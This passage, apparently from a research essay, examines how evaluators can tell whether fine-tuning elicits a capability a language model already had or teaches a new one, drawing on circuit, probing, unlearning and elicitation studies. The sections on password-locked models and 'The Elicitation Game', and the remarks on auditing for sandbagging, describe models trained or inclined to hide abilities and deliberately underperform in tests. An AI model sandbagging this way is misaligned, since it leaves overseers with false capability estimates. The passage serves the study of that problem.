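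They found another example in a generator trained on photographs of celebrities. It never produced women with hats from ordinary prompts during 2 million training steps, but it did when they intervened. These examples are simple combinations of features that the training images showed separately, so they are weak evidence about a skill with several steps, such as solving word problems.

### Tuning that changes many connections

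In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies chose tasks on which models already did well. They fine-tuned open models on five kinds of mathematics problem, such as finding the next term of a sequence. In their main comparison, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 16–40% to 79–100%.

At each stage of tuning, Wang and colleagues estimated how much every edge affected the output and took the top 5% as the circuit. The nodes stayed mostly the same, but the edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that tuning forms new circuits mainly by rewiring existing parts, not just by adding a few parts to an old circuit.

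Their figures probably make the rewiring look more drastic than it was. They sum the changes between successive stages, so an edge that left the circuit and came back counts twice. Calling an edge "new" also overstates the change. In a transformer, each head adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read, so nearly every possible connection exists from the start. An edge joins the circuit when its estimated importance rises into the top 5%, which can happen after only a slight change in ranking.

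The circuits found before tuning are also hard to interpret. They reproduced most of the model's behaviour, but that behaviour was largely wrong answers. However, when Wang and colleagues altered some of the problems, these circuits changed much less than those of a random network. Pre-training had therefore given the network some consistent way of processing the problems, though it may have been only a way of reading numbers and signs.

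More recent work also finds a mixture of old and new mechanisms. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions share many of their most important edges, but slightly fewer than a single model shares between prompts with low numbers and prompts with high numbers.

*TuCo* (2025) measures how much tuning contributed to a response without searching for circuits. It gives the original layer and the tuned layer the same input, subtracts one output from the other, and assumes the difference comes from new circuits that tuning added to the old ones. But the difference would be just as large if tuning had only strengthened an old circuit, so the method can't show whether tuning elicited a capability or taught it.

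### A probe that learns the task

The trivialization objection also applies to the tools. The activations for Beth's problem normally preserve the words of the problem, so a large enough probe could decode the words and compute the answer itself. A probe could do the same with activations from an untrained copy of Olmo 3 7B. If any probe is allowed, every network that preserves its input contains the answer to every problem a probe can learn to solve.

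Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing a probe's performance on the real task with its performance on a control task. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. The label for "dog" doesn't help predict the label for "cat", so a probe can only memorize the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

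| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest could have memorized most of it. Hewitt and Liang found that using fewer hidden units, using fewer training sentences and penalizing large weights could all raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy in tagging parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise it.

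Low selectivity doesn't prove that the network lacks the information. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it leaves open whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. High accuracy on random labels may not come from the probe alone, because activations that make it easy to tell words apart also make it easier to memorize a label for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

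A control works best when it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

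### A map that matches any network to any algorithm

Patching seems safer than probing because it tests what changes the output. But when information is spread over many neurons, the experimenter needs a map that translates the activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if using the map to swap a variable's value always has the same effect as it would in the algorithm.

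Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any function, passing this test doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task passes for every algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that the layers lose no information about the input and that some setting of the activations produces each possible output. The map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and set the activations so that the network gives the required answer.

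The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments, networks that could not solve it also matched the proposed algorithm. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a complicated enough map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of tests. In a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map gave almost perfect matches at every stage of training, although the model began to solve the task only at around step 3,000.

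Linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the match no longer held, as one would expect if the maps had memorized the names.

A linear map can also make two unrelated parts look connected. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but normally has no effect on anything. Suppose its value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, while another direction in the activations is −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. A map that gives the two equal weight treats their sum as one variable. With a singular verb, changing "man" to "woman" raises the sum from −4 to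 2, and the map splits this increase of 6 equally, adding 3 to each. The verb direction moves from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The intervention makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

They also found such false features in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Passing a patching test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a proposed mechanism.

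### Restoring a meaningful test

An evaluator can make these tests informative by restricting the probe or map and comparing networks. The probe should be simple, have a form fixed in advance, and learn from few examples. The evaluator should test it on names or numbers that were absent from its training, then train the same kind of probe on a carefully prepared untrained counterpart of the network, and also on random labels. The evaluator should judge the result by how much better the probe does on the real network and the real task than on these controls.

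The evaluator also needs evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. Removing the idle neuron in the example would leave every answer unchanged, which would show that the connection is false. Pruning gives less conclusive evidence in real models, because their parts are seldom completely idle, so it makes sense to combine several methods, as Jain and colleagues did.

With these restrictions, mechanism works fairly well as a cutoff. It includes a model that does the sums but omits the hash marks, because the model's arithmetic circuit is already active on ordinary prompts. It excludes the untrained counterpart on word problems. It should also exclude a network whose weights are an encrypted copy of a capable model, which a measure based on description length would include.

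But nobody has a principled rule for how simple a probe or map must be. A linear one can miss an ability that the network encodes in a more complicated way, while a flexible one can learn to do the task itself even if the network lacks the ability. An evaluator who limits the probe or map instead of the tuning therefore still has to justify the limit.

### Old parts in a new combination

Some tuned models combine parts they already had in a new way. Wang and colleagues tested this with problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Tuning raised accuracy from 0.9% to between 60% and 67%. They merged the circuits for the two separate operations and compared the result with the circuit for the whole problem. Of the 100 most important edges, 69 were the same. The circuits for the two separate operations already had 51 in common, which makes this overlap less striking.

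Before tuning, the model had mastered neither of the two skills it needed to combine. It solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and 40% of multiplications and divisions. If those rates held for each step and the errors were independent, it would have solved about 7% of the two-step problems. It solved 0.9%, so tuning probably improved both the individual steps and the way the model combined them.

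A model doesn't have a latent capability just because fine-tuning reuses its existing parts. If reuse were enough, the trivialization objection would succeed again, because every network has parts that multiply and add, and even the random layers that Zhong and Andreas studied contained parts useful for adding ten-digit numbers. It makes more sense to credit the original model with what each part could already do, and to treat the combination as a separate capability that needs its own evidence.

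Patching could provide some of that evidence. The evaluator would give the untuned model the problem (61 − 45) × 45 and insert activations that represent 16 where the multiplication circuit takes its first number. If the model then output 720, and the same method worked with other numbers, it could already do the second step, the multiplication. If it could also do the subtraction, the missing piece would be the link between them. The model would still lack the two-step skill, but an evaluator worried about a dangerous task would want to know that only the link was missing, because a short tuning run might add it.

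## Testing a cutoff on models whose hidden abilities are known

Evaluators can check any cutoff, whatever it limits, by calibrating it on models whose abilities they already know. They tune each model within the limit, then count how often the cutoff misses an ability the model had before tuning and how often it credits the model with one it lacked. They need both error rates to weigh a tuning result as evidence using Bayes' rule. Experimenters created one such known case when they taught a model a related skill before measuring its excess description length.

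Estimating a cutoff's error rate precisely requires testing it on many models. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes ten models that lack an ability, and none of them reaches the target. If the cutoff wrongly credited such models 26% of the time, it would still judge all ten correctly about 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out an error rate that high. Ruling out a rate of 2% would take about 150 models with no errors, and few groups could afford to pre-train that many. The existing experiments therefore give only rough error rates.

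### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password brings out the ability without changing any weights, so the weights must already contain it. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password to see how much of the ability came back. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects.

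When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a multiple-choice answer contains little information and is easy to memorize. A cutoff of 100 examples would include the hidden ability on code and mathematics but could exclude it on MMLU. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues found that putting solved examples in the prompt did not raise the scores.

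Tuning also released abilities that the examples did not cover. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and when a model had locked abilities in both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped release the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. Tuning on a subject that was not locked was not very effective, so an evaluator has to choose examples from the area where the model underperforms.

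The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the task was to explain errors in code, models tuned on the reference explanations never matched their performance with the password, however many explanations they trained on. They came very close when Greenblatt and colleagues instead used explanations from the strong model that the locked models had learned to imitate. Tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, many of them wrong, left much of the hidden ability unrecovered. An evaluator who tunes a new model on an older model's answers, as Anthropic did when testing Claude 3, could therefore underestimate the new model.

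The result of reinforcement learning depended on how often the locked model succeeded without the password. It recovered most of the performance on code when the locked model imitated a model with a billion weights. It worked less well on mathematics, where that small model hardly ever found a correct solution to reinforce, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built models whose hidden abilities were harder to bring out. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Newer methods may work as well as fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations instead of its weights. It matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models and also released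 locked coding abilities. However, those coding models had ordinary password locks, which are weaker than the ones Hofstätter and colleagues designed.

### A subject missing from pre-training

Calibrating a cutoff also requires models that lack the ability but can still read, unlike an untrained network. Developers can make such a model by leaving one subject out of its pre-training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights, about the size of Olmo 3 7B, on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents on one sensitive area of biology. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens about that area over 10,000 steps, and the test scores remained low. Methods that suppress knowledge after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

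Tuning on unrelated text separated the two kinds of model more easily. General Wikipedia articles quickly restored the scores of models in which O'Brien and colleagues had only suppressed the subject, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because unrelated text can't supply the missing knowledge.

The tuning on 305 million tokens was only 0.06% of pre-training, so it doesn't show whether a 1% limit, which would allow 18 times as many tokens, would exclude the filtered models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give a fuller comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They removed biology articles from the training data of some models. On another model, they used unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. They then tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model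 did. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test with medicine in *DETER*.

| Model | Tokens about the subject in tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology unlearned after pre-training (Shilov and colleagues) | 13 million | Matched the ordinary model's loss |
| Biology filtered from pre-training (Shilov and colleagues) | 85 to 92 million | Matched the ordinary model's loss |
| Medicine filtered from pre-training, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | 0.1 million | Matched the ordinary model's loss |
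| Area of biology filtered from pre-training (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million | Scores remained low |

Half of the tuning text in Shilov and colleagues' test was about other subjects. If we count all of it, the unlearned model needed about 0.7% as many tokens as were used in pre-training, and the filtered models needed nearly 5%, so a 1% limit would sort them correctly. The same limit would wrongly count medicine as a hidden ability of the model trained without it, because that model needed only about 0.0005%. It relearned medicine with less than a hundredth of the tokens that the unlearned model needed to recover biology, so no single number of tokens could sort all of these models.

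The difference probably comes from the target. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well each model predicted text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Their target was the loss of an ordinary model that had not been tuned on such papers, and a filtered model might reach that loss by learning the papers' style and vocabulary without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, and learning the style does little to help a model answer those.

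Some knowledge of the subject may also survive the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering a blunt instrument, because it removes text related to a subject rather than exactly the text that builds a capability. Evaluators can therefore presume, but not be certain, that a filtered model lacks the ability.

Models can relearn slowly for reasons other than missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also pre-trained a model on the filtered data with regular steps to make medical text harder for it to predict. It needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the target, about 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. A cutoff based on the amount of tuning would treat this resistance as a further lack of knowledge.

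### Tuning on some facts and testing others

A different design makes the amount of tuning much less important. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) asked whether unlearning removes facts or only makes them hard to reach. They applied three unlearning methods to facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pre-training, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others with four-choice questions.

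The tuning facts had to reveal nothing about the test facts. Suppose the tuning data include the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980, and a test question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The answer is 1975, but the tuning data would have been the same if it had been 1978. So if the tuned model reliably picks 1975 over 1978, the information must have come from its weights.

More formally, let T be the tuning data, θ the weights before tuning and V the correct answer to a test question, with all four options equally likely. If T and θ together contain no information about V, then

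P(correct answer | T, θ) = 1/4

for every training method and any amount of computing. The untrained counterpart of Olmo 3 7B could train on the 628 facts forever and would still be expected to score 25% on the others. The trivialization objection therefore fails for this test even without a limit on tuning. The trainer can still supply a great deal, such as the answer format and the habit of answering correctly, but none of it distinguishes the right years from the wrong ones.

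Deeb and Roger measured the result with

recovery rate = (test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (test accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. If the original model scored 80%, the unlearned one would score at least 70%, far above chance. Most of the information had evidently stayed in the weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller Llama model. After tuning on 10% or 30% of the facts that unlearning had targeted, the model recovered much of its knowledge of the rest.

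Deeb and Roger tested whether their facts were independent by inventing people with random birth years and fine-tuning a model that had never seen them. After training on some of the birth years, the model's accuracy on the others was 31.2%. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but the margin of error was about 5.5 points, and they kept the best result from several settings.

They also taught a model invented birthdays, then trained it to conceal some of them while still giving others. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining the model on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

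Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some earlier tests of unlearning put so much new information into the model that they may have taught it the facts again. They recommend adding as little information as possible. If the test facts are independent of the training facts, though, the trainer can add a lot without spoiling the result.

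A failure to recover the facts is much weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact by a separate mechanism, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test can therefore establish that knowledge was present, but not that it was absent.

### Testing independent parts of a skill

Skills are harder to divide than facts, because learning one part of a skill often helps with the rest. Deeb and Roger excluded skill-based questions from one of their datasets for this reason, and cite coding as an ability that would be hard to split into independent parts.

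*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* includes a simplified model of the ideal case. The inputs fall into separate groups, each with its own rule, and learning one rule improves predictions only in that group. If a skill divided this way, tuning on one group could not teach the model the rules for the others, so any improvement on those would have to come from something the model already had.

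Greenblatt and colleagues' results across subjects come close to this ideal. A few hundred demonstrations of code could not teach a model mathematics, so when a model improved at mathematics after training on them, it very probably had the ability already.

For GSM8K, an evaluator could tune a model on word problems that need only addition and subtraction, then test it on problems about percentages. The tuning data would not include an explanation of what percentages are or how to calculate them. But better reading and more careful working would help with both kinds of problem, so a higher score on percentages would not prove that the model could calculate them before tuning.

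The evaluator therefore needs a control that reads and adds well but can't calculate percentages. If the same tuning raises the original model's score on percentages by 40 points and the control's by 5, general improvement is unlikely to explain the difference. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the equivalent control for unlearning, a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten material, which ideally would recover nothing from the tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' models show that filtering pre-training data is possible at Olmo 3 7B's size, though theirs had less than a tenth as much pre-training.

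### How artificial and natural hidden abilities differ

A cutoff that works on password-locked models might not work in most evaluations. Evaluators rarely test locked models, and usually want to know about an ability that a model picked up in pre-training but that nothing has prompted it to show.

Locked models are probably easier to tune. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained theirs to perform the hidden task well, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. To test whether adding the lock late mattered, they trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions. Networks that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skill as those that acquired the lock through fine-tuning. Both still needed few examples, but the difference could be larger in a model with billions of weights.

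*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that underperform because of their goals or their reasoning about the situation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports earlier research finding that tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most of the behaviours researchers train into model organisms. Successful elicitation may therefore show only that the trained-in concealment was easy to remove.

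*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should keep the general abilities of the model it came from, because a damaged one reveals little about capable models with ordinary training. If the test model is damaged, an evaluator could also mistake the general damage for a hidden ability that resists tuning.

Facts that researchers add to a model can behave differently from those it learned in pre-training. When Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to invented birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, compared with at least 88% for pre-trained facts. If the original model scored 95%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 26%, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) suggests that invented facts are easier to remove because they have fewer connections to the rest of what a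 model has learned.

Natural latent knowledge also varies in strength. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examines how a model learns the identifiers of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical traits. During fine-tuning, the model learned identifiers earlier and faster when its existing latent knowledge of them was strong rather than moderate. A password-locked model has the full ability but shows it only when one condition is met, while a pre-trained model may have only a weak association that tuning has to strengthen. A limit of four examples, chosen because it works on locked models, would probably miss many of these weaker abilities.

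## Setting a cutoff for a purpose and reporting the result

Raising a limit on training examples from four to five can hardly turn elicitation into teaching, and the same seems true of every later increase of one example. Yet enough of these increases lead to the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3 7B's pre-training, which was clearly teaching. A critic could conclude that any cutoff is arbitrary, and that the distinction between eliciting and teaching is therefore meaningless.

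### The heap paradox

This argument has the form of the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates it with wheat. One grain does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either. The argument also works backwards. A million grains make a heap, and removing one never changes that, so a single grain makes a heap. The backward version for fine-tuning starts with trillions of tokens and concludes that even one example teaches the capability. The two versions contradict each other, so the reasoning must be wrong somewhere, even if it is hard to say where.

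Philosophers disagree about what the mistake is. Some think there is a sharp line but nobody can know where it is. Others think there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and a statement is true if it holds for all of them. A third group thinks truth comes in degrees. The clear cases stay clear under all three theories. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, observes that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, although nobody has specified exactly how few hairs make a person bald.

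If many limits are acceptable, an evaluator can judge some models without choosing a single limit. Suppose that any limit between 100 and 100,000 examples would be reasonable for word problems. A model that needs 20 examples is within all of these limits, and a model that needs 300,000 is within none. A model that needs 5,000 is within some limits and outside others, so its verdict is unsettled, and counting the examples more precisely would not settle it. This middle category has vague edges too, since the evaluator has no better reason to start it at 100 examples than at 101.

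There may also be no answer to which of two models is closer to having a capability, since one might need fewer examples and the other less compute. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so that neither is clearly redder.

This reply shows that a cutoff can be useful without being exact, but not that an evaluator has chosen the right quantity to limit. A single example can teach a model a fact about recent news, so when a test covers such facts, even fine-tuning on a few examples isn't clearly elicitation.

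### How the purpose settles the line

A purpose can make a vague boundary sharp. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000) imagines someone who needs enough grains of coffee. It is hard to believe that one grain could make the difference if the coffee is for a drink to wake up, but one grain can if the coffee is for tipping a finely calibrated balance with twenty coins on the other side. A spending limit also gives a sharp boundary. If an evaluator asks what someone could obtain for $500, a tuning run that costs $501 is outside the limit. The evaluator still has to choose the $500, but can defend it with evidence about who might misuse the model.

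In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane describes a new apple sorter who can see exactly how big each apple is but has to learn from a supervisor which ones count as large. MacFarlane argues that the supervisor is proposing a shared plan for using the word "large", not giving the worker more information about the apples' sizes. On this view, two evaluators who agree on every measurement but set different cutoffs have different plans, and they should ask which plan suits the job. The comparison is imperfect because the worker can see each apple's size, while an evaluator knows only that some number of examples was enough with the methods tried. A better method might need fewer, so some disputes about cutoffs are partly about facts.

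A scientist who wants to know what pre-training produced should limit the information that the trainer supplies during fine-tuning. The amount of computation matters much less, and it can be large provided that the untrained counterpart and a control trained on unrelated data still fail with the same amount.

To compare two models, an evaluator needs to use the same test and search equally carefully for good settings for both. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) describes fixing the amount of data and comparing performance, or fixing the performance and comparing the data needed. The exact cutoff often doesn't matter, but it does if a different cutoff would reverse the models' ranking. Suppose model A scores 50% after 100 examples and 55% after 10,000, while model B scores 20% and 70%. Model A is better with a limit of 100 examples, but model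 B is better with 10,000.

If the question is what someone with a given budget could obtain, whether tuning elicits or teaches a capability no longer matters in itself. A model that someone can teach to design a toxic molecule for $500 is as worrying as one that already had the ability. The distinction still helps with predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* argues that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while a capability they would have to teach presents a higher and more predictable barrier. The most useful baseline also changes, from an untrained network to what the same person could achieve with other available models.

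### Estimating what a budget could obtain

METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines (2024) for measuring what a model can do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, then sorts the remaining failures by how easy they are to fix. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would work on almost any task, as with refusals and simple formatting mistakes. It calls a failure "real" if there is no obvious fix, as with errors in mental arithmetic that the model can't avoid doing. Some failures fall in between, because an easy fix for one task would cause problems on others.

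The evaluator corrects spurious failures during the final test or counts those runs as successes. The evaluator tries to reduce real failures by improving the model on separate practice tasks, but does not correct any real failures that remain in the final test. The model that worked out Beth's cookies but left out the hash marks would therefore pass, and the model that answered 48 would fail. The cutoff depends on the kind of failure as well as the amount of tuning.

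In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do this work within a month. It warns that the result will be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and may be too low if they miss failures that are easy to fix. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, and it described them as informed guesses.

An evaluator who wants an upper limit on what others could do with a model has to match their effort. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably have more people and skill than the lone terrorists it stands in for but couldn't match everyone who works on open models. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This only works while the developer keeps the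 weights secure, because it can't withdraw them once they're public.

A cutoff based on an attacker's budget does not cover every risk. Redwood Research separately considers whether ordinary inputs could trigger dangerous behaviour in a deployed model without anyone trying to cause it. One such concern is a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. Testing such a model requires fine-tuning strong enough to remove the underperformance, regardless of what a human attacker could afford.

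### Reporting a curve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reported a curve of score against program length, rather than a result for a single length and target score. They tried many programs and kept those that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. The curve for the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B shows that its GSM8K score with 100,000 bits is far below its best score. An evaluator can also plot score against the number of examples, compute or money. Such a curve would show that whether model A or model B scores higher depends on the budget, which a single verdict would not show.

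However, a decision-maker often needs a yes or a no. If a developer has promised stricter security for any model with a certain capability, a curve alone doesn't show whether the promise applies. Someone has to choose a cutoff on the curve, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can pick one that avoids the stricter security. It is better to choose the cutoff in advance and still publish the whole curve. The curve also covers only the methods that the evaluators tried, so an attacker with a better method could get a higher score for the same budget.

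A report could also describe how close the original model was to succeeding. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* classifies tuning as elicitation if it increases the likelihood of behaviour that the model could already produce within a finite budget. It distinguishes behaviour that the model produces reliably, behaviour that appears only in repeated attempts, and behaviour that requires a series of unlikely steps. These categories are more informative than a yes or no, but their boundaries are also vague. They also depend on the sampling method, the scoring method and the available computation, so the report has to state all three.

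### A procedure for tuning and reporting

An evaluator can combine a curve with a verdict by working in this order:

1. State the purpose, the version of the model that counts as the original, the test, the target performance and the cutoff. Do this before any tuning, and measure the original model's score with the prompts and scoring rules that the final test will use.
2. Tune the model on several amounts of data. Give the untrained counterpart and a control trained on unrelated data the same search for good settings.
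3. Record the number and source of the examples, the compute, the savings and the information supplied in bits. Include the work that went into selecting or writing the examples.
4. Test the tuned model on material that the tuning data could not have taught it.
5. Read the failed answers and describe what went wrong. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests that another team should later try.
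6. State the verdict together with its purpose. "Unsettled" is an acceptable verdict, and a failure to reach the target should not become a claim that the capability is absent.

The table shows this procedure applied to Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, mostly using results from Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Several entries are missing because their study was about the superficial alignment hypothesis and wasn't designed to follow this procedure.

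| Item | Result for Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|
| Version tested | End of pre-training, before midtraining |
| Target performance | Not fixed in advance; the best score, 67.6%, stands in for it |
| Score before tuning | Between 2.6% and 29.6%, the range for three models |
| Untrained counterpart | 1.1% at best |
| Control trained on unrelated data | Not measured |
| Examples | At most 395,000 |
| Compute | About 0.006% of pre-training, assuming three passes over exercises of 300 tokens |
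| Savings in examples | Above 0%, which is too weak a bound to be useful |
| Information supplied | At most about 5 million bits |
| Shortest program without the model | Not measured |
| Test on independent material | Not measured |
| Mechanism before and after tuning | Not measured |

On the table's assumptions, tuning processes about 356 million tokens. A single GPU would take about 13 hours at the 7,700 tokens per second that Ettinger and colleagues reached on each GPU. Someone with a small budget could therefore probably use one GPU and the MetaMath exercises to bring the model to 67.6% within a few days, including some runs to find good settings.

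The scientific conclusion is less complete. Pre-training clearly made the target much easier to reach, but we can't tell whether the pre-trained network could already solve most of these problems without a control that could read but not calculate. A lower target, such as 40%, would also give a more useful bound on the savings.

### When the measures disagree

Morris and colleagues' run with 13 trained numbers used 7,500 problems and 90,000 attempts, so a cutoff of 1,000 examples would exclude it. A cutoff of 5,000 bits would easily include it, because the 13 numbers hold only 208 bits. A claim about what the model already contained should be judged by the number of bits, which limits what the trainer could have added. For an estimate of what someone could afford, the cost of generating and scoring the attempts matters more, and the small number of bits doesn't reduce that cost.

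Some disagreements come from different estimates of the same quantity. For SmolLM3, the tuned weights take about 50 billion bits to store, while the tuning data takes only 30 million. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also discuss storing only the change in the weights, which would take 3 billion bits at about 1 bit per weight. The evaluator should use the lowest figure that comes with a working way to reproduce the result.

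Different restrictions on training can also lead to opposite conclusions. In a 2025 paper that Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, researchers counted knowledge as superficial only if training the output layer alone could reveal it. This layer turns the network's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Training it alone didn't produce good results on GSM8K, so the researchers concluded that tuning for reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same restriction on Olmo 3 7B and also got poor results, but other methods did much better with shorter programs. The output layer can hold far more information than those programs, since a layer that converts 4,096 numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens has about 410 million weights.

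In such a case, the successful method should count for more, because the failure shows only that changing the output layer was not enough.
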